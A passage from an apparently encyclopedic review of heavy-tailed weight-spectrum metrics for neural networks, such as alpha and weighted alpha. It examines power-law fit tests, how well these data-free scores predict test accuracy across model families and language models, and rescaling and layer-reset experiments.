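| VGG19, last dense layer | 2.07 | 0.059 | Yes | Rejected |

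The alphas for AlexNet and VGG19 are identical to those from 2018, and so are the comparisons with the truncated power law. Of these six layers, Martin and Mahoney assigned only VGG19's last dense layer to the truncated version. In the 2018 results, "power law" therefore seems to mean that no alternative was significantly better. A distribution can beat its rivals and still fit poorly, and only the p-values test whether it fits well in its own right. (Anyone repeating the comparison should know that Martin reads a negative likelihood ratio as support for the power law in his walk-through. In the software he used, it supports the alternative.)

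*A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions* (Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2012) notes that the Clauset method can reject a power law even for data simulated from one. For spectra, the p-values are probably biased in the opposite direction. The test's artificial data sets consist of independent values, whereas the eigenvalues of one matrix tend to be spaced apart and so follow their underlying distribution more closely. A spectrum with a true power-law tail should therefore pass the test more easily than independent data would, which may be why the two successful layers have p-values so close to 1. The Hill plots do not depend on the choice of cut-off.

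The rejected fits are still reasonable approximations. In 2018 the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for AlexNet's first dense layer was 0.053, so the observed and fitted cumulative shares never differ by more than about five percentage points. With up to 4,096 eigenvalues, a difference of that size is enough to rule out an exact power law. Thamm and colleagues accept that the tails are heavy, but they conclude that the exponent is only a heuristic tool for characterising spectra and doubt that trained layers belong to any class of heavy-tailed random matrix.

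### Tests on newer models

Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the comparison of distributions in an appendix to their November 2026 paper. They first used 100 small networks trained on MNIST digits and pooled the eigenvalues of each layer across all of them, which gave 51,200 values for each of the first five layers and 1,000 for the last. The log-normal, the truncated power law and the stretched exponential all fitted significantly better than the power law in every layer. The power law fitted better than the exponential in all layers except the last.

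This result is weak evidence for or against the claims made for large networks. The theory predicts isolated eigenvalues, rather than a power law, in small networks trained on an easy task. The average alphas in these networks ranged from 3.8 to 4.8, a range in which the estimator is unreliable. Pooling 100 networks also mixes 100 slightly different tails, and with so many values even a slight bend in the tail becomes statistically significant.

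Their tests on five public models are more relevant. ResNet34 and ViT classify images, and the other three are language models. The table gives the share of layers where each comparison gave a significant result.

| Model | Layers | Truncated power law beat power law | Log-normal beat power law | Power law beat exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 37 | 38% | 27% | 11% |
| ViT | 50 | 18% | 14% | 8% |
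| GPT2 | 49 | 14% | 6% | 14% |
| GPT2-Large | 145 | 12% | 0% | 10% |
| Pythia-1B | 64 | 3% | 0% | 8% |

In most layers, the test did not favour any distribution. It never favoured the power law over the log-normal or the truncated power law. The second result is uninformative, because a truncated power law with c = 0 is a plain power law, so the truncated version can never fit worse. The last column is more damaging to the power-law claim, because an exponential distribution does not have a heavy tail, yet in at least 86% of layers the test could not show that the power law described the tail better. The tails in these layers may still be heavy, since a short tail may contain too few eigenvalues to distinguish the candidates. But a straight line in a plot of such a layer is not evidence of a power law.

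Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that the cut-off can be unstable. Several cut-offs may give almost equally small distances, so a little noise can change which one is chosen. In one experiment with small networks, many fits used fewer than the minimum of 50 eigenvalues that Clauset and colleagues suggest. When the researchers required at least 50, a trend that outliers had obscured became much clearer. An alpha should therefore always be reported with the number of eigenvalues used to fit it.

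Their main text omits the "1 +" from the formula for alpha, which would give an alpha of 0.96 for the toy tail. They computed their alphas with WeightWatcher, so the error should not affect the results.

### What alpha measures without a power law

Defenders of the theory reply that a finite matrix cannot have an endless tail, so one should expect only a truncated power law. Martin pointed out that the tails of real layers drop off quickly, and that the truncated version has an extra parameter to fit the drop. Wilson and colleagues state the theory as allowing either a pure or a truncated power law, then avoid choosing between them by modelling the whole spectrum with the High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur distribution. In 2026 Martin claimed only a "finite-window" power law, which holds over a limited range of eigenvalues.

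This answer makes the claim more plausible but harder to test, since many curves look straight over a short enough range. It also changes what alpha means. The exponential factor in a truncated power law accounts for part of the steepness, so the exponent comes out smaller than in a plain power-law fit to the same data, and the two values are not interchangeable.

The other answer is that alpha can be useful even if the tail is not a power law. Rearranging the formula shows that 1/(α − 1) is the average of ln(λ/λ_min) over the tail, so alpha depends only on the ratio of the tail's geometric mean to the cut-off. This ratio is 2.83 for the toy tail. An alpha of 2 corresponds to a ratio of 2.72, an alpha of 3 to 1.65 and an alpha of 4 to 1.40. Alpha is therefore a valid measure of tail shape for any spectrum.

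The weakness of the fitting procedure is that alpha can depend on the cut-off, the point where the tail is taken to start. In a true power law, alpha is the same wherever the tail starts. If the tail bends, alpha changes with the cut-off, which the procedure chooses separately for each layer. Two layers with identical upper tails can then have different alphas because their cut-offs differ.

### Which claims need a true power law

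Ranking networks by accuracy requires only alpha, the fitted slope of the tail. If average alpha falls as accuracy rises across a series of models, the ranking works whatever the tail's exact shape, even if a power law fails a goodness-of-fit test. The same is true of using alpha to find under-trained layers or to decide how much of a layer to prune. The evidence for these uses has to be a correlation between alpha and something measured on data.

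Fixed thresholds work only if a given alpha, such as 2.1, means the same thing in every layer. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* gives the healthy range as 2 to 4 and counts layers above 4 as under-trained. Mason-Williams and colleagues give the healthy range as 2 to 6, so a layer with an alpha of 5 is well trained by their standard but under-trained by the first.

Assigning a layer to a class of random matrix requires a power law, because μ is a power-law exponent. Martin and Mahoney's claim that heavy-tailed layers have no size scale separating signal from noise also requires a power law. A truncated power law has a size scale, at eigenvalues of about 1/c, but this scale marks the end of the tail rather than the edge of the noise.

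Martin's 2026 explanation of why the best layers have an alpha near 2 also relies on a power law. He considers the sum of the eigenvalues in a band, for example between Λ and 2Λ. When alpha is exactly 2, every band has the same sum. At 2.5, each band's sum is about 0.7 times that of the band below it, and at 1.5 it is about 1.4 times. If the tail never ended, the total would be infinite for any alpha of 2 or less, and a few of the largest eigenvalues would dominate. Martin therefore proposes 2 as the boundary between stable learning and overfitting.

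In a real layer the tail ends, so the change at an alpha of 2 is gradual. The tail of AlexNet's first dense layer runs from a cut-off of about 0.4 to a largest eigenvalue of about 30, or roughly six doublings. Over that range, the eigenvalues in the top doubling would add up to 1.4 times those in the bottom one at an alpha of 1.9, and 0.7 times at 2.1, with the total staying finite throughout. Martin describes the preference for values near 2 as an empirical finding that these arguments support, and the finding itself needs only a fitted slope. Treating 2 as a sharp limit, however, requires a very precise fit. Three of the VGG layers from 2018 have alphas of 1.95, 1.97 and 1.98, and whether they count as nearly ideal or slightly overfitted depends on the second decimal place.

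## Predicting test accuracy from weights alone

Alpha describes a single weight matrix, and a large network can have hundreds. To rank networks by accuracy, Martin and Mahoney combine the alphas from all the layers into one score per network. Since 2019, they and their colleagues have compared such scores with the published accuracies of several hundred networks. The scores often track accuracy well among networks of one design but do much worse across designs. Ordinary weight norms, which require no theory of heavy tails, often predict accuracy about as well.

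### How the scores work

The comparisons mainly use five scores. Each is an average over the network's layers, and a lower value should mean a better network. The logarithms are to base 10.

| Score | Value for one layer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Log Frobenius norm | log of the sum of the eigenvalues | Scale |
| Log spectral norm | log λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue | Scale |
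| Average alpha | α | Shape |
| Weighted alpha | α × log λ_max | Both |
| Log-alpha norm | log of the sum of all λ^α | Both |

The toy tail of 1, 2, 4 and 8 has an alpha of 1.96. Its log Frobenius norm is log 15, or 1.18, and its log spectral norm is log 8, or 0.90. Weighted alpha is 1.96 × 0.90 = 1.77. To get the log-alpha norm, we raise each eigenvalue to the power 1.96, which gives 1, 3.9, 15.1 and 58.9, and take the log of their sum, 78.9, which is 1.90. This is close to weighted alpha because the largest eigenvalue makes up three quarters of the sum. Martin and colleagues therefore treat weighted alpha as an approximation to the log-alpha norm when alpha is small.

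A two-layer network might have an alpha of 2 and a largest eigenvalue of 100 in its first layer, and an alpha of 4 and a largest eigenvalue of 10 in its second. The base-10 logarithms of the eigenvalues are 2 and 1, so the layers contribute 2 × 2 = 4 and 4 × 1 = 4, and weighted alpha, the average of these, is 4. The average alpha is 3, and the average log spectral norm is 1.5.

Suppose more training gives the second layer a heavier tail, with an alpha of 3 and a largest eigenvalue of 20. The average alpha falls to 2.5, which should mean a better network, but the log spectral norm rises to 1.65, which should mean a worse one. The second layer now contributes 3 × 1.30 = 3.9, so weighted alpha hardly changes, at 3.95. A heavier tail usually comes with a larger top eigenvalue, so the two factors in weighted alpha often change in opposite directions.

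If a layer's largest eigenvalue is below 1, its logarithm is negative and the effect of alpha reverses. With a largest eigenvalue of 0.1, the layer contributes −2 at an alpha of 2 and −3 at an alpha of 3, so a heavier tail makes the score worse. Whether this happens can depend on the factor 1/N in the definition of X. Including the factor lowers a layer's contribution by α log N, which is about 9.1 for AlexNet's first dense layer. The 2021 comparison uses the weights as they are, without the factor. (Any change of scale affects the score, even one that leaves the network's answers unchanged.)

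### Why multiply alpha by the largest eigenvalue

Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, arrived at weighted alpha by way of an older measure of complexity, the product of the norms of a network's layers. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so this measure amounts to an average log norm. Networks with smaller norms should be less complex and generalise better. But heavier tails tend to go with larger norms, which would make them a bad sign. To reconcile the two theories, they proposed that for each layer

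α log λ_max ≈ log ‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Weighted alpha would then be close to the log Frobenius norm.

The derivation covers square random matrices with extremely heavy tails, where one eigenvalue accounts for nearly the whole sum of the eigenvalues, so ‖W‖² is about N λ_max. The ratio log ‖W‖² / log λ_max is then about 1 + log N / log λ_max. Since λ_max grows as N^(4/μ−1), this equals 1 + μ/(4 − μ). The proposed relation is that this ratio is about alpha. For these matrices alpha is 1 + μ/2, so the relation holds only if μ/(4 − μ) is close to μ/2.

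The two expressions are equal at μ = 0 and μ = 2, but they are 0.33 and 0.50 at μ = 1, and 3 and 1.5 at μ = 3. Martin and Mahoney use simulations and measurements on trained networks to support extending the relation to real layers, most of which they place between μ = 2 and μ = 4. They acknowledge that the derivation is informal and justify the score by how well it works.

### The 2019 comparison

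The 2019 preprint tested weighted alpha on more than 50 image classifiers that other people had trained on ImageNet, using their published accuracies. The score tracked accuracy best in the VGG models. It fell from 1.84 for VGG11, which had 68.97% accuracy, to 0.81 for VGG19 with batch normalisation (a technique that rescales the signals between layers), which had 74.27%. The more accurate model had the lower score in 27 of the 28 possible pairs among the eight VGG models and in 96 of the 105 pairs among the 15 ResNets.

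The four most accurate ResNets had scores between −0.67 and −1.74. Martin and Mahoney attribute the negative values to the internal scaling of ResNet weights, which brings the largest eigenvalue below 1. In at least some layers of these ResNets, a lighter tail therefore improves the score, although under the theory a heavier tail should improve it.

They also tried 11 smaller families, and classed eight as successes and three as counterexamples. In FDMobileNet, accuracy rose from 44.23% to 65.30% across three models while the score rose from 6.40 to 7.10. The seven MeNet models showed no pattern. ResNeXt had only two models, and the better one had a slightly worse score.

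The count of successes is generous. It includes SqueezeNet, whose two models are in the wrong order. The one with 58.69% accuracy scored 2.55 and the one with 58.18% scored 1.56. The gap in accuracy is tiny, but the same could be said of ResNeXt. Three other successful families had only two models, and a score unrelated to accuracy would order a pair correctly half the time.

### The 2021 comparison of public models

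Martin and colleagues expanded the test in 2021 and compared weighted alpha and the log-alpha norm with the two plain norms. For each family of models they fitted a straight line relating the score to the reported accuracy or error, and they used three measures of how well it worked:

- R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1.
- The root-mean-square error is the typical distance of a model from the line, in percentage points.
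- Kendall's tau uses only the order. It is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. For the VGG models of 2019, this gives (27 − 1)/28 = 0.93.

(The signs differ between papers. Here a positive tau always means that a lower score goes with higher accuracy.)

Their main examples are four series of image classifiers. The table gives R² for each score.

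| Series | Models | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha | Log-alpha norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 8 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, larger collection | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

(The paper lists six VGG models, but it plots eight, and a tau of 0.93, which it reports, is impossible with six.)

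All four scores correlate strongly with accuracy in every series. The spectral norm performs best in VGG and DenseNet, while the alpha-based scores do best in the 19 ResNets. The typical error in the ResNets is 1.8 points for weighted alpha and 2.8 for the spectral norm.

However, small series like these are an easy test. In the five-model ResNet series, all four scores had a tau of 1. The models differ mainly in their number of layers, from 18 to 152, and accuracy rises with each increase, so counting layers would rank them just as well.

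### Averages over 27 series

The larger test drew on a public collection of more than 450 image classifiers. After exclusions, 211 models remained, forming 27 series across 17 families and five datasets. Most used ImageNet. With four scores per series, there were 108 regressions, which the summary table's caption wrongly lists as the number of models.

The summary table can't be right, since it gives an average R² of about 3.9 for every score. The supplement lists the results for each series, and averaging those gives the following.

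| Score | Mean R² | Mean error (points) | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log Frobenius norm | 0.66 | 1.38 | 0.65 |
| Log spectral norm | 0.59 | 1.83 | 0.52 |
| Weighted alpha | 0.68 | 1.24 | 0.64 |
| Log-alpha norm | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.64 |

The alpha-based scores clearly beat the spectral norm but have no real advantage over the Frobenius norm, which is the total of the squared weights and takes no fitting. Weighted alpha had the higher R² in 17 of the 27 series and the Frobenius norm in the other ten.

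Without the two series trained on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs, the comparison looks better for weighted alpha, with a mean tau of 0.71 against 0.63 for the Frobenius norm. On those two series, weighted alpha had taus of −0.33 and −0.20, while the Frobenius norm had 1.00 and 0.87. Martin and colleagues write that they left this dataset out because it had too few models, although it appears in their tables.

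Other exclusions depended on the results. They removed two EfficientNet models that looked like outliers on the plots, and they dropped a series of ResNeXt models trained on CIFAR-100 because it showed no trend with the norms. According to its caption, the summary table covers only architectures whose scores correlated positively with test error. This selection makes every score look more reliable than it would be on a new family. Seven of the 27 series also have only four models, despite a stated minimum of five.

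In the VGG family, the results depend heavily on which models are included. Weighted alpha had an R² of 0.92 across the eight VGG models above, but an R² of 0.27 and a tau of 0.42 across the 12 VGG models in the larger collection. The spectral norm still had an R² of 0.75 and a tau of 0.79 across those 12 models.

### GPT and GPT-2

The 2021 paper also tested language models. OpenAI's GPT and the smallest GPT-2 have the same architecture, but GPT-2 was trained on a larger and better dataset and generates far better text. All four scores wrongly ranked GPT above GPT-2.

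| Model | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha | Log-alpha norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.64 | 1.72 | 7.01 | 7.28 |
| GPT-2 small | 2.04 | 2.54 | 9.62 | 9.87 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.08 | 2.58 | 9.74 | 10.01 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.85 | 1.99 | 7.67 | 7.94 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.86 | 1.92 | 7.17 | 7.51 |

Martin and colleagues traced the problem to GPT's largest eigenvalues, which are unusually small in many layers. They call this scale collapse. It lowers both the norms and weighted alpha, which includes the factor log λ_max. Alpha alone ranked the two models correctly. In GPT it rose to as much as 12 in the later layers, while in GPT-2 small it never exceeded 6 and was lower on average.

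They concluded that average alpha is the right score for telling poorly trained models from good ones, and weighted alpha for ranking good models. The GPT-2 series fits this conclusion. Weighted alpha fell from 9.74 for the medium model to 7.17 for XL, while average alpha barely differed between sizes (3.82 for medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for XL).

This makes the scores harder to use on an unfamiliar model. To know which score to trust, the user must already know whether the model is well trained, which is what the scores are meant to measure. The key comparison also covers only one pair of models, and the explanation came after the result.

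A compressed version of ResNet20, an image classifier, had a test accuracy of 91.02% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.45% for the original. The original had larger spectral norms, so ranking by norm wrongly favoured the compressed version. Average alpha was lower for the original, as the theory predicts for the more accurate model. But two of the original's layers had alphas far above 6, which Martin and colleagues interpret as a sign that those layers were poorly trained. They conclude that compression improved the model in this respect, even though it reduced accuracy.

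### Rankings hold within a family, not between families

Weighted alpha can misrank networks with different designs. In the 2019 data, VGG13 had a better (lower) score than SE-ResNeXt-50, 1.65 against 1.81, but its accuracy was 69.66%, compared with 79.00% for SE-ResNeXt-50.

The problem goes beyond the weighting. In Martin and Mahoney's 2018 fits, the dense layers of the VGG networks all had smaller alphas than those of the more accurate ResNets. If a smaller alpha meant a better network regardless of design, the VGG networks would be the more accurate ones.

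Martin and colleagues found that alpha in VGG networks rises from about 2 in the first layers to about 5 in the last convolutional layers, then drops to between 2 and 2.5 in the dense layers. In ResNet152 it stays near 2 until close to the end. They interpret a low, steady alpha as a sign that information passes well from layer to layer, which they call correlation flow. But in DenseNets alpha is erratic and reaches about 8, although these networks are about as accurate as mid-sized ResNets. Martin and colleagues suggest that DenseNets have too many connections and that many of their layers are poorly optimised, and they advise caution in comparing very different architectures.

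How one turns a convolutional layer into a matrix also matters. Its weights have four dimensions (filter height, filter width, input channels and output channels). Martin and colleagues take one matrix for each position in the filter, so a 3 by 3 filter with 64 input and 64 output channels gives nine 64 by 64 matrices, each with only 64 eigenvalues from which to fit a tail. They chose this method over two alternatives because it was the fastest. An average over layers then mixes these small matrices with those from dense layers, which have thousands of eigenvalues.

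### Simpson's paradox in a prediction contest

Public models differ from one another in many ways. The 2020 NeurIPS contest Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning provided a more controlled set. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) analyses about 150 of the contest's image classifiers. The 96 networks in Task 1 resemble VGG and were trained on CIFAR-10. The 54 in Task 2 are stacks of a different kind of layer and were trained to read photographed house numbers. Task 1 has six sub-groups and Task 2 has four, each of a fixed depth. Within a sub-group, the networks differ mainly in batch size, dropout and the penalty on large weights.

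Separating the sub-groups matters because pooling them can reverse a trend that appears within each one (Simpson's paradox). The following table shows such a reversal in six invented single-layer networks.

| Depth | Test accuracy | Alpha | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 90% | 3.0 | 2.40 | 7.20 |
| Shallow | 89% | 3.4 | 2.30 | 7.82 |
| Shallow | 88% | 3.8 | 2.20 | 8.36 |
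| Deep | 94% | 4.0 | 1.50 | 6.00 |
| Deep | 93% | 4.4 | 1.45 | 6.38 |
| Deep | 92% | 4.8 | 1.40 | 6.72 |

Among the shallow networks, a lower alpha always goes with higher accuracy, and the same is true among the deep ones. But every deep network has both a higher accuracy and a higher alpha than every shallow one. Of the 15 pairs in the pooled set, alpha therefore ranks the six within a depth correctly and the nine that mix depths incorrectly, which gives a tau of −0.2. The spectral norm ranks all six pairs within a depth incorrectly and all nine that mix depths correctly, so its pooled tau is +0.2.

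The product of the two, weighted alpha, ranks all six networks correctly. But if the best deep network had a log spectral norm of 2.0, its weighted alpha would be 8.0, and it would rank behind two of the shallow networks.

Martin and Mahoney found this pattern in Task 2. Within each sub-group, alpha fell as accuracy rose, but over all 54 networks it rose with accuracy. The spectral norm did the opposite. In Task 1, pooling the sub-groups did not change the direction of either trend. The table gives the average tau within sub-groups for six scores, again with positive values for the expected order. Fit distance is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of the power-law fit, which should be lower in better networks.

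| Score | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Fit distance | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Log Frobenius norm | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Log spectral norm | −0.61 | −0.36 |
| Weighted alpha | −0.11 | 0.53 |
| Log-alpha norm | −0.10 | 0.53 |

Average alpha had the expected sign in all ten sub-groups, with taus from 0.10 to 0.87. This is some of the best evidence for it, because the networks within each group had the same design and depth and differed only in their training and the width of some layers. The spectral norm had the wrong sign in all ten.

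Martin and Mahoney conclude that scale metrics capture large changes of architecture such as depth, that shape metrics capture changes in training settings, and that weighted alpha succeeds because it combines the two. Task 2 supports this, because the paradox disappeared with weighted alpha. Task 1 does not support it, because weighted alpha had an average R² of 0.09 and the only strong correlation within a sub-group was in the wrong direction, with a tau of −0.70. The two parts of the score seem to have cancelled each other there, as in the two-layer example.

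Martin and Mahoney suggest that many Task 1 networks were overtrained. In most of the task's sub-groups, networks with higher training accuracy had lower test accuracy. If they were overtrained, weighted alpha fails on the kind of network a user would most want to detect. The contest rated each measure by a causal criterion over all the models of a task, but Martin and Mahoney used simple correlations within sub-groups because an aggregate rating would have hidden the paradox.

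### Test accuracy and the generalisation gap in language models

Contests and comparisons of this kind have usually tried to predict the generalisation gap. For image classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly, ranking models by gap is nearly the same as ranking them by test accuracy. Language models rarely fit all their training data, so the two rankings can differ, and the model with the smaller gap may do worse on test data.

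In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022; conference version 2023), Yang, Theisen and colleagues, including Martin and Mahoney, tested what each of 28 metrics predicts. They trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, varying the number of training sentences from 160,000 to 2.56 million, along with the learning rate and the network's width or depth. They measured translation quality by BLEU, which scores how closely a machine translation matches a human one.

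Yang and colleagues first followed each network through training and compared every metric with BLEU from epoch to epoch. Shape metrics tracked BLEU best. Scale metrics tracked the generalisation gap well, but most of these norms grew as the translations improved. Yang and colleagues reject reversing the sign of the norms to use them as predictors, because other studies found the opposite relationship and a reversed norm would fail in those settings.

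The rate of an exponential curve (which has no heavy tail) fitted to the eigenvalues had the highest median correlation, followed by the cut-off rate c of a truncated power law. Both ranked above the alphas. Yang and colleagues class these rates as shape metrics, but strictly they aren't, because they depend on the scale of the weights. The rate of an exponential is one divided by the average distance of the eigenvalues above the starting point, so doubling every weight cuts the rate to a quarter but leaves alpha unchanged. A falling rate may therefore partly reflect the same growth in the weights that raises the norms. The fit distance of the truncated power law doesn't depend on scale, and it was also among the best metrics.

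Yang and colleagues then varied one training setting at a time. Several shape metrics ranked the models almost perfectly when only the number of training sentences changed, and also did well when only the learning rate changed. Most did well for width, but stable rank failed because it grows with matrix size. Varying depth was uninformative because BLEU barely changed between four and eight layers. When they added models with very large learning rates (1.5 and 2.0), the pooled trend reversed, another case of Simpson's paradox.

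Yang and colleagues also grouped the models by the amount of training data and picked the best learning rate and depth for each group. Among these well-tuned models, heavier tails went with higher BLEU, but among badly tuned ones they could go with lower BLEU. They write that the theory applies to well-trained models, so the failures do not contradict it. But, as with GPT, a user with only the weights cannot tell whether a model is well trained.

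The last test was the closest to practical use. It covered 51 pretrained language models from the Hugging Face library, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and checked whether larger models had lower scores within each of eight series. The test used size as a proxy for quality, so it cannot show whether a score picks the better of two models of equal size. Shape metrics did better than scale metrics on average, but none had a strong rank correlation. In a grid of 24 small BERT models, the cut-off rate c correctly favoured wider models but wrongly favoured shallower ones, whereas the fit distance correctly favoured wider and deeper ones. Plain alpha did better than the truncated power law scores on the pretrained models, the reverse of the result for the translation models.

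The best of the 28 candidate metrics changed from one test to the next. With that many candidates, some will do well on any one set of models by chance, so a fair test would choose the metric in advance. Wilson and colleagues' free-energy score of October 2026 is another candidate.

### Comparisons and predictors from other groups

Martin and Mahoney co-authored all four of the studies above that computed alpha-based scores for large sets of networks. Other groups have often studied a somewhat different question. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang and colleagues compared many measures on a large number of image classifiers. According to Martin and Mahoney, the networks covered a narrow range of designs, and most of the measures required training or test data. The measures that Yang and colleagues adopted from this study are norms, distances from the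 starting weights, margins (how far a correct answer is ahead of its nearest rival) and bounds from learning theory. These measures are meant to predict the gap between training and test accuracy.

In 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues criticised that approach in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They argued that an average over many experiments can hide both failures and successes, and that researchers should judge a measure by how well it holds up when conditions change. By that standard, Task 1 of the contest and the bird photographs would matter more than the averages in judging weighted alpha. Mason-Williams and colleagues' November 2026 paper is the most direct independent challenge to the claim that alpha itself tracks performance.

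Other researchers have used machine learning to find the relation between weights and accuracy. For *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues assembled 120,000 small convolutional networks trained on four datasets, and trained predictors to estimate each network's accuracy from its weights. Predictors given only a few simple statistics of the weights reached an R² above 0.98. The predictors could also rank networks trained on a dataset they had never seen.

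This is strong evidence that weights contain information about accuracy, and it comes from a much larger sample than any test of alpha. But the result doesn't depend on heavy tails. A learned predictor can use any regularity in the weights, including traces of the training settings, and it needs thousands of networks with known accuracy before it can predict the accuracy of a new one. Martin and colleagues welcome the finding as support for their basic idea, but they doubt that results from such small networks apply to the large models they study.

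*A Case for Dataset Specific Profiling* (2022) describes these networks as having four layers and random starting weights, and tries to extend the approach to a large network pretrained on ImageNet. It also reports that another group used weights saved early in training to predict final accuracy better than methods that extrapolate the accuracy curve. Such a predictor could save computing time by stopping unpromising runs, but it would still have to learn from earlier runs which weights are promising.

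## Changing the spectrum on purpose to see whether accuracy follows

The evidence for alpha as a signal of accuracy is mostly correlational. A heavy tail might make a network accurate, or good training might produce both. Either explanation is good enough for ranking networks, provided the correlation holds for new ones. But an engineer who alters training to lower alpha needs the tail itself to matter, or alpha to at least indicate a fault that training can correct.

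To help separate these cases, one can change the spectrum while keeping the network's answers the same, or fix the spectrum and train, and then check whether accuracy follows. Mason-Williams and colleagues ran several experiments of this kind in a November 2026 paper. They took the strategy from Dinh and colleagues, who in 2017 examined the idea that networks generalise well when training ends in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely raise the error. Dinh and colleagues showed that one can make the region much sharper without changing what the network computes.

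### Rescaling two layers

The simplest intervention rescales two consecutive layers of a network that uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying the first layer's weights and any biases by a positive number b multiplies its outputs by b, because ReLU preserves positive factors. Dividing the next layer's weights by b cancels this change. The network then gives the same answer to every input, but the first layer's eigenvalues have been multiplied by b² and the second layer's divided by b².

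Mason-Williams and colleagues prove that a suitable b can push a layer's norms, weighted alpha or log-alpha norm above or below any chosen value. Alpha, the stable rank and the soft rank do not change, because they depend only on the ratios between eigenvalues.

They add that averaging a score over both layers leads to the same conclusion, but this is only partly correct. The two-layer network used earlier to explain the scores has an alpha of 2 and a largest eigenvalue of 100 in the first layer, and an alpha of 4 and a largest eigenvalue of 10 in the second.

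| Average over the two layers | Original | First layer × 10, second ÷ 10 | First layer ÷ 10, second × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Log spectral norm | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Weighted alpha | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The average log spectral norm and the average log Frobenius norm do not change, because the first layer gains exactly what the second loses. Weighted alpha multiplies each layer's change by that layer's alpha, so the average shifts by (α₁ − α₂) × log b, which is (2 − 4) × 1 = −2 in the middle column. The log-alpha norm shifts by the same amount. Both averages stay fixed only if the two layers have the same alpha.

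Norms without the logarithm behave differently again. The average of the two largest eigenvalues is 55 in the original network. A large b can raise it without limit, but no value of b brings it below 31.6.

Of the four scores that Martin, Peng and Mahoney compared on public models in 2021, the two older norms therefore pass this test when averaged, while the two from heavy-tail theory fail it. A lower weighted alpha should indicate a better network, but it is possible to halve this network's weighted alpha without changing any of its answers.

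Ordinary training does not multiply one layer by ten and divide the next by ten, so weighted alpha can still be comparable across networks that share a design and a training method. The comparison is riskier when the scaling conventions differ, as in the ResNets whose weighted alphas were negative.

More recent versions of the theory avoid the rescaling problem. In his paper of 5 November 2026, Martin divides each layer's eigenvalues by their average before analysing them, and argues that the shape of the spectrum, not its scale, determines a layer's quality. When its free parameter is set to the best value, the free-energy score of Wilson and colleagues depends only on the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean, which rescaling does not change. However, that score uses only the network's final layer, so replacing a middle layer with noise would not affect it.

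### Resetting a layer to its starting weights

Rescaling cannot change alpha, so Mason-Williams and colleagues needed another method. They relied on an earlier finding by Zhang, Bengio and Singer that some layers of a trained network are robust, meaning that resetting their weights to the starting values, or even to new random ones, has little effect on accuracy. Other layers are critical, and the network fails without their trained weights.

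They used their 100 MNIST networks, each with six weight matrices and no shortcuts between layers. Average test accuracy was 96.8%, and each layer's average alpha fell between 2 and 6, the range they take as the theory's sign of a well-trained layer. They then reset one layer at a time to its starting weights. In a separate test, they replaced the layer with new random weights from the same distribution. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

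| Layer | Size | Alpha after training | Loss after reset | Loss with fresh random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 by 512 | 4.82 | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 512 by 512 | 4.21 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 512 by 512 | 4.13 | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 512 by 512 | 4.14 | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| 5 | 512 by 512 | 4.19 | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| 6 | 512 by 10 | 3.79 | 7.0 | 86.8 |

A reset layer is a random matrix again, and its alpha is usually high. Among 10,000 random 512 by 512 matrices, the median alpha was 9.0 and the mean 11.0. Resetting one of the middle layers therefore usually moved its alpha far outside the range of 2 to 6, but lowered the network's accuracy by less than two points.

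The paper calls such changes "functionally preserving", which is an overstatement, because a reset, unlike rescaling, produces a different network that behaves similarly. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 1.9 points, which raised the error rate from 3.2% to between 4.6% and 5.1%, so the networks made about one and a half times as many mistakes. The test loss also rose by 0.30 to 0.36. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, the typical probability that the network gave to the correct digit fell by a quarter or more.

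The difference between the last two columns is harder to dismiss. A layer's starting weights and a fresh set of random weights are drawn from the same distribution, so their spectra look alike. Yet resetting layer 4 to its starting weights lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while giving it fresh random weights lowered accuracy by 87. No score based on that layer's eigenvalues alone could have predicted the difference.

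*Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports the rank correlation between alpha and accuracy for each layer, pooling the reset and re-randomised cases. The correlations range from −0.21 to 0.13 and average −0.05. With 200 cases per layer, chance alone would produce values of about ±0.07. The two most negative correlations, −0.19 and −0.21, exceed this in magnitude and have the sign that the theory predicts, but they are too weak to be useful.

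Replacing a layer's trained weights with its starting weights works, while replacing them with fresh random weights fails, because the rest of the network learned alongside the starting weights. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that fresh random weights did less damage when each had the sign of the corresponding starting weight. They also tested measures that need data. One runs the test images through the original and replaced layers and counts how often a neuron switches on in one but not the other. Its average rank correlation with accuracy was −0.78.

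### Whether the high alpha is a mistake

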